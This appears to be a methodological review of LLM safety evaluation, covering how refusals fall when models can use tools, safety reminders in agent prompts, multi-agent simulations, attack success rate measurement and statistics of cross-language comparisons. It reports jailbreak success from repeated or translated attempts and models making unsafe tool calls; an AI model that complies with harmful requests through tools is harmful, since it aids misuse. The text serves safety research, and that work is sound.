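| Model | Chat | Agent system prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Tools visible, told to act |
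|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

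A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when no tools were available. When the models could see tools but were still told to answer in words, refusals were 6 to 39 percentage points lower than in chat. When the models were told to act, refusals were 16 to 84 points lower than in chat.

Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted refusal rates with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B each refused about 94% of the requests in chat. When given tools and an instruction to act, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%.

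The change in scoring method could account for part of the drop in refusals. A guard model judged the answers given without tools, but once tools were visible, software checked for calls to the harmful functions. However, the scoring was the same in the last two columns, and refusals still fell between them in every model. An agent that tried to comply but called the wrong function would probably count as having refused, which would make the models look safer with tools than they were.

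A model without safety training would presumably refuse few requests in either setting. If so, most of the gap exists because safety training carries over poorly from words to actions. Tests of earlier checkpoints could confirm this.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused. This resembles the failures in some low-resource languages, where a model detects harm but answers anyway.

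The drop seems to be smaller in commercial models, though the evidence comes from a different kind of test. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) used three sets of harmful requests to test models that process both images and text. With tools, commercial models failed to refuse 26.3% of the requests, up from 22.1% without them, and open models failed to refuse 47.7%, up from 40.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average failure rate without tools, at 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them.

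### Safety instructions for agents

An operator could try to close the gap between a model's refusals in chat and its tool use with a safety instruction in the system prompt. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models, using 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote a chat version and a tool version of each request and counted how often a model refused the first but responded to the second with an unsafe tool call, such as one with a missing or faked approval. Under ordinary tool prompts, models made unsafe calls for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. The table breaks these rates down by system prompt.

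| Model | Neutral | Safety reminders | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The safety reminders removed most of the unsafe calls in Gemma and Llama, but almost none in Mistral. In Qwen they lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 24 percentage points, about as much as in Llama, but the rate was still 39%. An operator who tested the reminders on Gemma and then switched to Mistral would get much less protection than the tests suggested.

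The columns don't cover exactly the same requests. Each rate is based only on requests that the model refused in chat under that system prompt, and safety reminders may lead it to refuse additional, more borderline ones. Dividing unsafe calls by all harmful requests would give a fairer comparison. The tool versions also named the tools to use, so this difference in wording may explain part of the gap between chat and action.

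Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rates may reflect less tool use overall rather than stronger safeguards.

Changing the model's activations wasn't an easy alternative. Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal to its strength in chat, which prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Strengthening the signal further almost eliminated unsafe calls but also blocked harmless tool use or made the output worse.

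### Long conversations and groups of agents

In Fukui's simulations, a safety instruction seemed to help in English and do harm in Japanese. The simulations changed several aspects of the setting at once. Ten agents played residents of a closed facility over 15 turns, while scripted events increasingly pressured them to accept coercion.

Refusals became rarer late in the English conversations, even when all ten agents had the safety instruction. They refused between 37% and 75% of the time at turns 5 and 6, but 11% at turn 12 and 2% at turn 13. The demands had changed by then, from forced intimacy to expelling a resident into the cold, so the length of the conversation may not be the cause. To test whether length matters, a researcher would have to make the same request at the start of some conversations and late in others.

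The reversal comes from the first of four studies, which ran 150 simulations on Llama 3.3 70B. Fukui's abstract describes all four as preregistered, but the methods section states that this one was exploratory, so preregistration supports only the follow-up studies and not the two headline results. Both results compare groups in which all ten agents had the instruction with groups in which none did. The 95% confidence interval for the Japanese rise runs from 0.06 to 1.92 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

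Whether the Japanese effect is harmful depends on the outcome, an index of group behaviour with three parts:

$$\text{index} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{sexual words}) - z(\text{protective words})$$

Here $z$ subtracts each part's average and divides by its standard deviation to put the parts on a common scale. Software counted words from a list and classified text in brackets or between asterisks as private thoughts. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, treats private thoughts as a sign of withdrawal, as when a patient in group therapy stops talking to the others.

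The second study, with 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, shows which part of the index accounts for the difference. The table gives the average change when all ten agents had the instruction, compared with when none did.

| Part of the index | Eight languages where the index rose | Eight languages where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Private thoughts | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual words | −0.23 | −0.20 |
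| Protective words | +0.08 | +0.27 |

Sexual language declined about equally in both groups of languages, and the small difference in protective language could be due to chance. The groups clearly differed only in private thoughts. In the eight languages where the instruction supposedly did harm, it mainly led agents to write more text in brackets or asterisks. That may matter, but it's weak evidence that a safety instruction made the agents more dangerous. In the first study's Japanese simulations, agents with the instruction refused forced intimacy 74% of the time, twice as often as in English. Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals appealed to group harmony instead of confronting anyone, but such appeals made up about 89% of protective messages with or without the instruction.

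Fukui sorted the languages into two groups of eight by whether the index rose or fell, which guaranteed the reported result that the groups differed completely. Later simulations with three, five or seven instructed agents allow a fairer check. From three to seven instructed agents, the average index moved in the expected direction in 12 of the 16 languages, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The differences between languages may be real, but the average change was only about 0.1 in either direction. The effect sizes for individual languages are unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. For Italian, it lists a rise of 1.52, but the averages it gives differ by only 0.01.

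In the third study, Fukui tried to correct the Japanese result by telling agents to address one another by name. The index rose instead of falling, but the difference from the standard instruction could have been due to chance.

The fourth study repeated the comparison on two other models, with ten simulations for each combination of model, language and instruction. The table gives the change in the index in standard deviations.

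| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (first study) | −1.84 (p < .001) | +0.77 (p = .038) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (p = .012) | −0.50 (p = .269) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (p = .167) | −0.14 (p = .745) |

The index didn't rise in Japanese in either model, and the improvement in English was statistically clear only in GPT-4o-mini. The instruction also failed the study's check that it was working as intended, which required agents with the instruction to use at least 20% more protective words than agents without it. Neither model reached that level in either language.

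Fukui suggests that culture helps explain the differences between languages, citing a correlation of 0.474 between a second index, "dissociation", and power distance, a measure of how far people in a country accept unequal power. With only 16 languages, this could easily be chance (p = .064). Dissociation adds private thoughts and protective words and subtracts sexual words, so it rises when an instruction works as intended by making agents more protective and less sexual. In the eight languages where the first index fell, these two changes account for the whole increase in dissociation. The correlation therefore can't show that culture predicts where a safety instruction does harm.

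A simpler explanation is that the instruction was in English in every simulation, so agents writing in Japanese had to apply a rule in another language. Fukui acknowledges this possibility. Simulations with the same instruction in Japanese would test it, but none of the four studies ran any.

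## What can comparing released models say about which training works?

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's training, instructions or tools and measured the effect. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models, but anyone can test the released versions. However, differences between the safest and least safe models may not be due to how their developers trained them.

Nobody assigned training methods to released models at random. A developer that can afford a new kind of preference training can probably also afford a better base model, more text in other languages and a filter around the finished product. It may also release its model later, after learning from competitors' failures. A developer can therefore affect the rate of unsafe answers through its training method, but also through the base model, its capability, the training data, the release date and the filters.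 A comparison of released models measures all these effects together, so the other differences confound the effect of the training method.

Outsiders often can't see what else might explain a difference between models. Among the leading open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, only Olmo and Apertus have public training data and code. Qwen, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Llama were released with their parameters but not their training data. With commercial models, outsiders may not even know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

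In training experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B refused more than three times as many harmless requests as Llama-3.1-8B or Apertus-8B after the same refusal and preference training. The cause is probably how the models already differed before this training, including in their developers' earlier safety work. Someone comparing only the finished models might instead blame Olmo's high rate on a worse training recipe.

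### What an attack success rate measures

Two attack success rates can also differ because they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as survival among the patients in a trial estimates survival among all such patients. Four choices determine which probability it is:

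- the goals, meaning the population of harmful requests that the test set represents;
- the conditions, such as the system prompt, the randomness setting and what the attacker knows;
- the success criterion, which defines an unsafe answer;
- the aggregation, which turns the results of individual attempts into one result per request.

Their main example concerns aggregation. Huang and colleagues had reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established attack. For the new attack, they collected 392 answers to each request, and a classifier picked the one most likely to be harmful. For the established attack, they collected one answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed with probability

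$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} = 0.98$$

The 58-point difference therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B 50 times and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

How two models compare can also depend on how the results are aggregated. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated HarmBench prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues had made roughly 870 variants of each original request. At least one variant succeeded for 42% of the requests that Qwen had refused in their original form, and for 74% of those that GPT-OSS had refused. GPT-OSS is therefore less safe against someone who keeps trying, even though the two models are equally safe against a single random prompt.

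This can happen because an average doesn't show how failures are spread across requests. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, only 2% will succeed even after ten attempts at each. If every request has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, about 18% will succeed at least once in ten attempts.

Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Ifebi and colleagues count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a garbled one, while Neuwinger and colleagues count only unsafe help.

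Some requests labelled harmful in safety tests may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of 160 supposedly harmful requests asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven and would not in two. MultiJail has the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate MultiJail's 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that answers such questions helpfully may look less safe than one that refuses them.

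Even with the same prompts and the same definition of success, a judge's errors can make one model look safer than another. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to half the requests. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first model, and a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the second. It is right 80% of the time on both, but it labels 46% of the first model's answers unsafe and 60% of the second's.

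Real judges also treat models differently. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 6.5% to 7.8% but lowered DeepSeek's from 2.8% to 2.0%. GPT-5.2 may be slightly lenient towards a model from its own family, though three models are too few to tell. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model compared.

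### The gap between Olmo and Llama

Comparing how much two models' rates of unsafe answers change between languages removes some of the confounding. Olmo-3.1-32B's rate rises from 0.0% in English to 13.7% in translation, while Llama-3.3-70B's falls from 13.0% to 5.3%. The changes of +13.7 and −7.7 percentage points differ by 21.4 points, which economists call a difference-in-differences.

To see what it removes, split the rate for model $m$ in language $L$ into three parts:

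$$r_{mL} = a_m + b_L + c_{mL}$$

Here $a_m$ is whatever shifts this model's rate equally in every language, such as a generally stricter policy. The term $b_L$ is whatever shifts all models' rates equally in this language, such as a translation that weakens the prompts, and $c_{mL}$ is specific to the model and the language. Subtracting a model's English rate from its rate on the translated prompts removes $a_m$, and subtracting one model's change from the other's removes $b_L$, which leaves only differences in $c_{mL}$.

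Multilingual safety training is part of $c_{mL}$, but so are the amount of Albanian in the original training text and the mix of languages in later instruction data. To credit the 21.4 points to safety training, we have to assume that without it both models would have had the same gap between English and the other languages. Economists call the equivalent assumption parallel trends when they apply the method to changes over time. The assumption is hard to believe here because the two models were trained on different text.

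The contrast also varies between languages. It is 8.2 points in Japanese but 34.8 in Albanian. Olmo gave unsafe answers to 2–3% of requests in French, Spanish and Chinese, and to about 25% in Albanian, Bengali and Greek. Olmo's safety data may have covered French better than Greek, but its ordinary training text may have done so too.

The size of the contrast also depends on the test. The table uses figures from Neuwinger and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from the others.

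| English starting point | Olmo-3.1-32B, English to translated | Llama-3.3-70B, English to translated | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HarmBench requests | 0.0% to 13.7% | 13.0% to 5.3% | 21.4 |
| English HarmBench variants made from templates | 0.2% to 13.7% | 8.0% to 5.3% | 16.2 |
| Original requests from WildGuardMix, a second collection | 2.8% to 10.7% | 6.7% to 5.6% | 9.0 |

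The second row is a fairer comparison than the first, because the translated prompts also came from templates. The first row's English rates are based on only 200 requests, so Llama's 13.0% (26 unsafe answers) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 18%. All three contrasts have the same sign, so the two models probably differ in how they respond to a change of language, though we can't tell why from these figures.

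Olmo's earlier checkpoints are public, so for that model at least, researchers could measure the gap that existed before safety training and subtract it.

### How many independent models are there?

Adding more models seems like a way around the peculiarities of any two. But the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested are only 16 models at different randomness settings, and these settings hardly change a model's overall robustness. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation that lies between models rather than between settings of one model, is 0.997. A standard formula converts this into an effective sample size:

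$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{61}{1+(3.8-1)\times 0.997} \approx 16$$

Here $n$ is the number of configurations, $k$ is the average number per model and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. For comparing overall safety, the 61 configurations contain about as much information as 16 independent ones. They contain more for questions about individual prompts, because different settings of the same model agree only moderately on those.

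Counting configurations of the same model as independent makes results look too certain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of models that are least safe in English is 25% to 49% when configurations are counted this way, but 18% to 61% when only one configuration per model is used.

The study has fewer than 16 independent data points on training methods, because models from the same company are likely to share training data, staff and safety policies. Six of the 16 models come from Google, four from xAI, three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from DeepSeek. If each company uses one method for all its models, the study contains five independent choices of method.

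Researchers can allow for this by clustering errors by family, which means estimating uncertainty from the variation between families instead of between individual models. But the usual formulas assume many families. With only five, they tend to give confidence intervals that are too narrow, so a result can look significant when it isn't.

Comparing five model families can give only weak evidence that a training method works. Suppose two of them use a new method and both turn out safer than the other three. There are ten ways to choose two families from five, so if the method had no effect and every pair were equally likely to have used it, this result would occur one time in ten. Testing more prompts can't lower that probability below the conventional 5% threshold, but adding families can. If four of eight families used the method and all four were safer than the rest, the probability would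 be one in 70.

Results from one set of model families may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues' item response model ranked safe results above unsafe ones 94% of the time when a random fifth of the results was hidden from it, but only 83% of the time when a whole family was hidden. A table of average rates for each prompt and language did slightly better, at 86%.

Prompts also form clusters. The 173,743 translated HarmBench prompts in the study by Neuwinger and colleagues all derive from 200 requests, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole requests, each with every prompt derived from it. This avoids understating the margin of error for the models tested, but it doesn't show how a different developer's model would behave.

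### Adjusting for capability

If models with a new training method are also more capable, a researcher can try to compare only models of similar capability. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting for moderation analysis*, explain one way to make this kind of comparison, using survey data from 41,832 US adults. They ask whether the link between being lesbian, gay or bisexual and smoking differs between men and women. Within each gender, they check that lesbian, gay or bisexual adults overlap with other adults in age, education, income and other features. They then give more weight to people whose features are unusual for their group, so that the groups look alike, and compare smoking rates.

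For language models, the training method would replace sexual identity and the language group would replace gender. The features to balance would include capability and release date. Capability has to be measured in each language, since a high score on an English exam is weak evidence that a model understands a request in Swahili.

Lack of overlap between the groups is a serious obstacle. If every model with the new method is recent and capable, and every model without it is old and weak, no weighting can make the groups alike. Griffin and colleagues advise dropping cases that have no counterpart in the other group, even though the result then applies to fewer people. With five model families, dropping cases may leave nothing to compare.

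Researchers also have to measure capability before the safety training. Bansak explicitly assumes, more generally, that the treatment does not affect the features used for adjustment. Safety training can violate this assumption, as when Neuwinger and colleagues' training made Llama-3.1-8B worse at maths. Matching on final scores would pair this model with one without safety training that had been weaker from the start.

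Weighting can balance only the features that researchers have measured. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. Take a hidden filter, and let $p_1$ be its share among models with the new method and $p_0$ its share among the rest. If the filter changes attack success by $\delta_A$ points in English and $\delta_B$ in Swahili, it adds a false interaction of

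$$(\delta_B-\delta_A)(p_1-p_0)$$

In an invented example, 80% of the models trained with the method have a filter, compared with 20% of the others. The filter lowers attack success by 12 points in English and by 2 in Swahili. The false interaction is then (12 − 2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points, so the training would seem to help 6 points less in Swahili even if it worked equally well in both languages. For the filter to explain an interaction of 20 points, its effects in the two languages would have to differ by about 33 points, which is much less plausible.

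An interaction is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two effects being compared. In the smoking example, Griffin and colleagues found that unmeasured confounding could easily overturn the result for one gender but not for the other.

### When users choose the model

Usage logs contain real requests, whereas most safety tests use artificial prompts. But users choose their models, and different models may attract different users. Swahili speakers may prefer a model that writes good Swahili, and people with risky requests may prefer one that rarely refuses. If one model's log contains more unsafe answers, the cause may be the model's users rather than its training.

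Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study this problem for ratings of summaries and code. A reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate its summaries more highly. Their solution combines a small randomised experiment with a replay of recorded requests:

1. Assign a model at random to a small number of users and record how they rate its answers.
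2. From these ratings, estimate $r(x,y)$, the average rating of answer $y$ to request $x$.
3. Run every candidate model $a$ on the same recorded requests.
4. Average the estimated ratings of the answers each model gives.

In symbols, the value of model $a$ on request $x$ is

$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim a(x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $y \sim a(x)$ means that the answer comes from running the model on the request. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to recover this value under their assumptions. The logs can reduce random error in estimating the ratings, but however large they are, they can't replace the experiment.

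For some safety questions, the replay alone may be enough. Whether an answer contains instructions for a weapon depends only on the text, so a judge can score it without knowing who asked. An experiment is necessary when the harm depends on the user, as with advice to contact an embassy, which could harm an asylum seeker.

The proof covers only single exchanges, and it assumes that the recorded request contains everything about the user that affects the model's answer. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages also depend on the original model's replies. For example, a user may rephrase the request or give up after a refusal. Replaying those later messages to another model would test it on a conversation it might never have had.

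### Ranking the designs

The table ranks study designs by how well they can isolate the effect of a safeguard or training method.

| Design | Confounding it removes | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of users to safeguards | Differences between users and between models | Applies to one product and its users |
| One checkpoint trained both ways, with several seeds | Differences in base model, earlier data and developer | Applies to one checkpoint and to test prompts |
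| Successive versions from one developer | Whatever the developer keeps the same | Several things usually change at once |
| Matched models from different developers | Differences in the matched features | Unmeasured differences |
| Raw leaderboard | None | Every other difference between the models |

An operator can randomise users between two safeguards that both seem acceptable, so that no one is left unprotected, but the comparison needs many requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 1.0% to 0.5%, the operator needs about 4,700 harmful requests for each safeguard. If 1% of traffic is harmful, that means 470,000 requests in total per safeguard, and the same number again for every language examined separately.

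It is more practical for researchers to train one checkpoint in two ways, as Krasnodębska and colleagues did when they compared training languages. Researchers need to use several seeds, because the order of the training examples and other random choices affect the result. For example, the small advantage of English-only training over the twelve-language mix in the 8B model could be due to chance in a single run. Researchers also need to repeat the comparison on other models, because how well training carries over depends on the model.

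Successive versions of a model can differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which change made the model safer. Version 1.5 of Apertus 8B was much safer than the first version on translated HarmBench prompts, but it refused harmless prompts more than twice as often, which suggests that it refuses more in general. Its MMLU score also rose from 61.6% to 70.2%, so the developers changed more than how often it refuses.

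Comparing matched models can at least narrow the possible causes. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest, based on a panel of open models, that safety in other languages depends more on how developers aligned a model than on its size. The two first-generation Apertus models come from the same developer and have 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger one was less safe on translated prompts (13.0% compared with 10.1%) but safer on prompts adapted to local culture (6.0% compared with 12.2%). Size gave no consistent advantage in this pair, but that doesn't show that alignment caused the differences among the other models.

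A leaderboard can help someone choose a model, even though it can't show which training works. For example, Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 21.9% of harmful requests in Hungarian, compared with 1.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. A company with Hungarian customers could use these results to choose between the two models without knowing what caused the difference, as long as it planned to use them much as the researchers had tested them.

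### Languages differ in more than their resources

Low-resource languages have little training text and weaker translations, and they often use a different script. The model's tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces the model processes, may also break their words into many more fragments. Because researchers can randomise the training but not the language, even a perfect experiment on one checkpoint can't show which of these differences makes safety training less effective.

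Bansak offers a way to estimate the effect of a moderator that nobody randomised, such as how much training text a language has. The method splits the data by treatment. A researcher would first take only the untrained checkpoint and estimate how much having little training text changes attack success, comparing languages with similar scripts and translation quality. The researcher would then do the same for the trained checkpoint and subtract the first estimate from the second. Splitting the data by moderator, by measuring the effect of training separately in high-resource and low-resource languages, would leave two groups that also differ in script and translation quality.

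This works only if the researcher has measured every important difference between the languages and if comparable languages exist. Estonian and Swahili share the Latin alphabet with many high-resource languages. But Amharic, Armenian and Georgian each have a script that no high-resource language uses, so there is nothing to compare them with.

Hindi and Urdu offer a partial check because they share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but use different scripts. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of requests in Hindi and 24.0% in Urdu, while Llama-3.3-70B did so for 5.6% in Hindi and 9.6% in Urdu. Script may contribute to these gaps, but so may formal vocabulary, translation quality and the amount of training text. Researchers could show how much the script itself changes the effect of safety training by writing the same Hindi requests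 in both scripts and testing a model on each version before and after that training.

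## How can many possible moderators be tested without false findings?

Suppose a researcher tests three safety interventions in ten languages on 14 types of harm. For each of the 420 combinations, the researcher can test whether the intervention works better or worse than it does on average. At the usual 5% level, about 21 of these tests will be significant even if every intervention works equally well everywhere. About half of the 21 will suggest that an intervention works worse than average for some combination, and the researcher can easily invent a reason why safety training might do badly on fraud requests in Korean, for example.

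The best-known warning about false subgroup findings comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011) recounts in *Current misconception 3* that 804 patients given aspirin died within a month, compared with 1,016 in an equally large placebo group. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign and combined the two signs with the least promising results, Libra and Gemini. In that group, 150 patients died on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so aspirin seemed useless. Among Capricorns, it seemed to halve the death rate. Peto warns that researchers often report, and doctors often believe, subgroup results that are statistically no better than these.

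The right statistical test doesn't prevent false findings by itself. If each star sign had equal numbers of patients on aspirin and placebo, a test of whether aspirin worked differently for Libras and Geminis than for everyone else would give a p-value between .01 and .02. But the researchers chose those two signs after seeing the results, and there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12. Correcting for this by multiplying the p-value by 66 raises it far above .05.

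### Significant in one language but not in another

Many researchers test the intervention separately in each language instead of testing the interaction. If they find a significant improvement in English but not in Swahili, they conclude that the intervention works only in English.

In an invented example, a team tests 315 prompts per language before and after safety training, using different prompts each time. Attack success falls from 13% to 7% in English (p = .01) and from 12% to 9% in Swahili (p = .22). The effects differ by 3 percentage points (standard error 3.4, interaction p = .38). The data are compatible with equal effects in the two languages, but also with no effect in Swahili.

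Very different p-values can come from similar results. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a statistics blog post, compares p-values of .2 and .005, which most researchers would read as "nothing there" and "strong evidence". The corresponding estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, they differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, which would often happen by chance.

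Testing each group's effect for significance separately can also miss a reversal. If training lowered attack success by 4 points in English and raised it by 4 in Swahili, neither effect would be significant with 315 prompts (p = .10 for each), but the difference between them, the interaction, would be (p = .02).

### How many prompts an interaction needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single result, scored 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. It is 0.3 when the rate is 10%. With $n$ independent prompts per cell, the standard errors are

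$$SE(\text{rate})=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\qquad SE(\text{effect})=\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}\qquad SE(\text{interaction})=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The standard error grows with the number of rates compared, which is two for an effect and four for an interaction. With 315 prompts per cell, as in MultiJail, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × 0.3/√315, or 3.4 percentage points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true interaction has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 9.5 points here.

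The smallest difference in effect that the team could reliably detect is almost as large as the rate itself. If training lowered the rate by 5 points in English, the team could reliably distinguish English from a language in which training raised the rate by 4.5 points, but not from one in which it had no effect.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why this holds when the interaction is half as large as the average effect. With two equally large groups, the average effect has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and the interaction has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. The interaction is therefore a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so closing that gap takes 4² = 16 times as many prompts.

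The factor depends on assuming that the interaction is half the average effect. The first three rows of the table use the post's examples, with English and Swahili as the groups. The last row adds a case where the effect reverses.

| Fall in English | Fall in Swahili | Average effect | Interaction | Prompts needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
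| 30 points | 10 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 40 points | None | 20 | 40 | The same number |
| 60 points | A rise of 20 points | 20 | 80 | A quarter as many |

Large reversals are therefore the easiest interactions to detect. Moderate differences in size, which are probably more common, are the hardest.

A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When the interaction is statistically significant, its estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only exaggerated estimates are large enough to reach significance. A small study that reports a striking difference between languages has therefore probably overstated it, even if the difference is real.

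A study designed for one language can also have too little power to detect a difference in effect when a second language is added. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, considers a study with 80% power that researchers repeat with a second group, keeping the number of participants per cell the same. If the effect vanishes in the second group, the power to detect the difference between the groups (the interaction) is 51%. If the effect is 70% smaller there, detecting the interaction with 80% power requires four times as many participants in every cell.

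### Getting more from the same prompts

A researcher can send the same request to both checkpoints in every language, whereas each patient in ISIS-2 could take only aspirin or the placebo. Some requests almost always draw unsafe answers and others almost never do, and comparing results on the same request removes these differences.

If any two results for the same request have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the interaction becomes

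$$SE(\text{interaction})=\frac{2\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt n}$$

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tests whether models behave differently under evaluation in Indian languages, estimates this correlation at 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.31 for harmless ones. With a correlation of 0.45, the standard error in the MultiJail example drops from 3.4 to 2.5 points, and the smallest interaction the team can reliably detect drops from 9.5 points to 7.0. The team would need about 570 independent prompts per cell to get the same precision.

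The gain from reusing prompts can be much smaller. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biological research prompts, differences between prompts account for only 2.2% of the variation. That figure seems to include the large differences between models in the total variation. The usual formula for this type of regression excludes them and would give about 11% from the same estimates. Under either figure, reusing those prompts would narrow the margin of error only slightly, so a pilot run is worthwhile before relying on the gain.

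Reuse also affects the analysis, because treating 315 requests in ten languages as 3,150 independent prompts makes the overall rate look too precise and the differences between languages look too uncertain. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, but only by averaging out randomness in the answers. It can't remove the gaps that arise when a prompt gives unusual results in a particular language, as the car prompt did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

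Peto suggests another way to gain precision, which is to measure a more frequent or more sensitive outcome. In breast cancer trials, recurrence can give steadier subgroup results than death. For a language model, the equivalent could be a graded harm score or the reward gap that Zhao and colleagues used, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. This works only if the intervention affects the substitute in the same way as it affects actual unsafe answers.

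### Five steps, in order

No method can make 420 cells as informative as one. But researchers can limit false findings if they do the following in order:

1. Name a few primary moderators before seeing any results.
2. Test whether the effect varies at all.
3. Correct for the number of tests within a declared family.
4. Estimate the effect in each group with partial pooling.
5. Confirm the surviving findings on fresh prompts, languages or models.

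Much of the work on this problem comes from drug trials. In *WATCH*, Sechidis, Sun and colleagues (2024) set out a workflow for drug companies that want to know which patients a treatment helps most. It covers planning, preparing the data, exploring how effects vary and discussing the results with experts from several fields. They present it as a way to generate hypotheses, and warn against reporting exact error rates for an analysis that the team kept adjusting as results came in.

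### Naming moderators in advance

A useful declaration is specific enough that the results could contradict it. For example, a team could predict that English-only refusal training will lower attack success by fewer percentage points in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and name the test and judge it will use. The team also has to specify the scale, because an interaction measured in percentage points can disappear when the effects are expressed as ratios.

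Peto would give extra weight to a single subgroup analysis if the protocol predicted its direction. He warns that protocols listing several subgroup analyses as secondary outcomes can still produce seriously wrong answers. Sechidis and colleagues allow a longer list for exploration, often fewer than 10 to 15 variables. They ask teams to rate the earlier evidence for each variable as absent, low, moderate or high, and to record its direction. They expect "low" to be the most common rating.

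Naming a broad moderator also reduces the amount of data needed. Comparing five low-resource languages with five high-resource ones, with 315 prompts per language at each checkpoint, lowers the standard error from the prompts alone from 3.4 to 1.5 points. But the true effects also vary among languages within each group. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the full standard error is 2.4 points, and the team can reliably detect a difference of about 6.8 points. Even unlimited prompts would lower that only to 5.3 points, so adding languages helps more than adding prompts when the claim is about low-resource languages in general.

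### Testing for any variation at all

Before asking which language is different, a researcher can ask whether the results as a whole vary more than chance would make them. Suppose that safety training has these estimated effects on attack success in ten languages, in percentage points: −12, −11, −9, −8, −5, −4, −2, −2, −1 and +4. The average is −5, and each estimate is independent and has a standard error of 4. The usual measure of variation is

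$$Q=\sum_g\frac{(E_g-\bar E)^2}{SE^2}=\frac{226}{16}=14.1$$

If the true effect were the same in every language, $Q$ would average 9, one less than the number of languages, and would be 14.1 or more about 12% of the time. Chance could therefore plausibly have produced the whole spread of estimates, from a large improvement to an apparent reversal.

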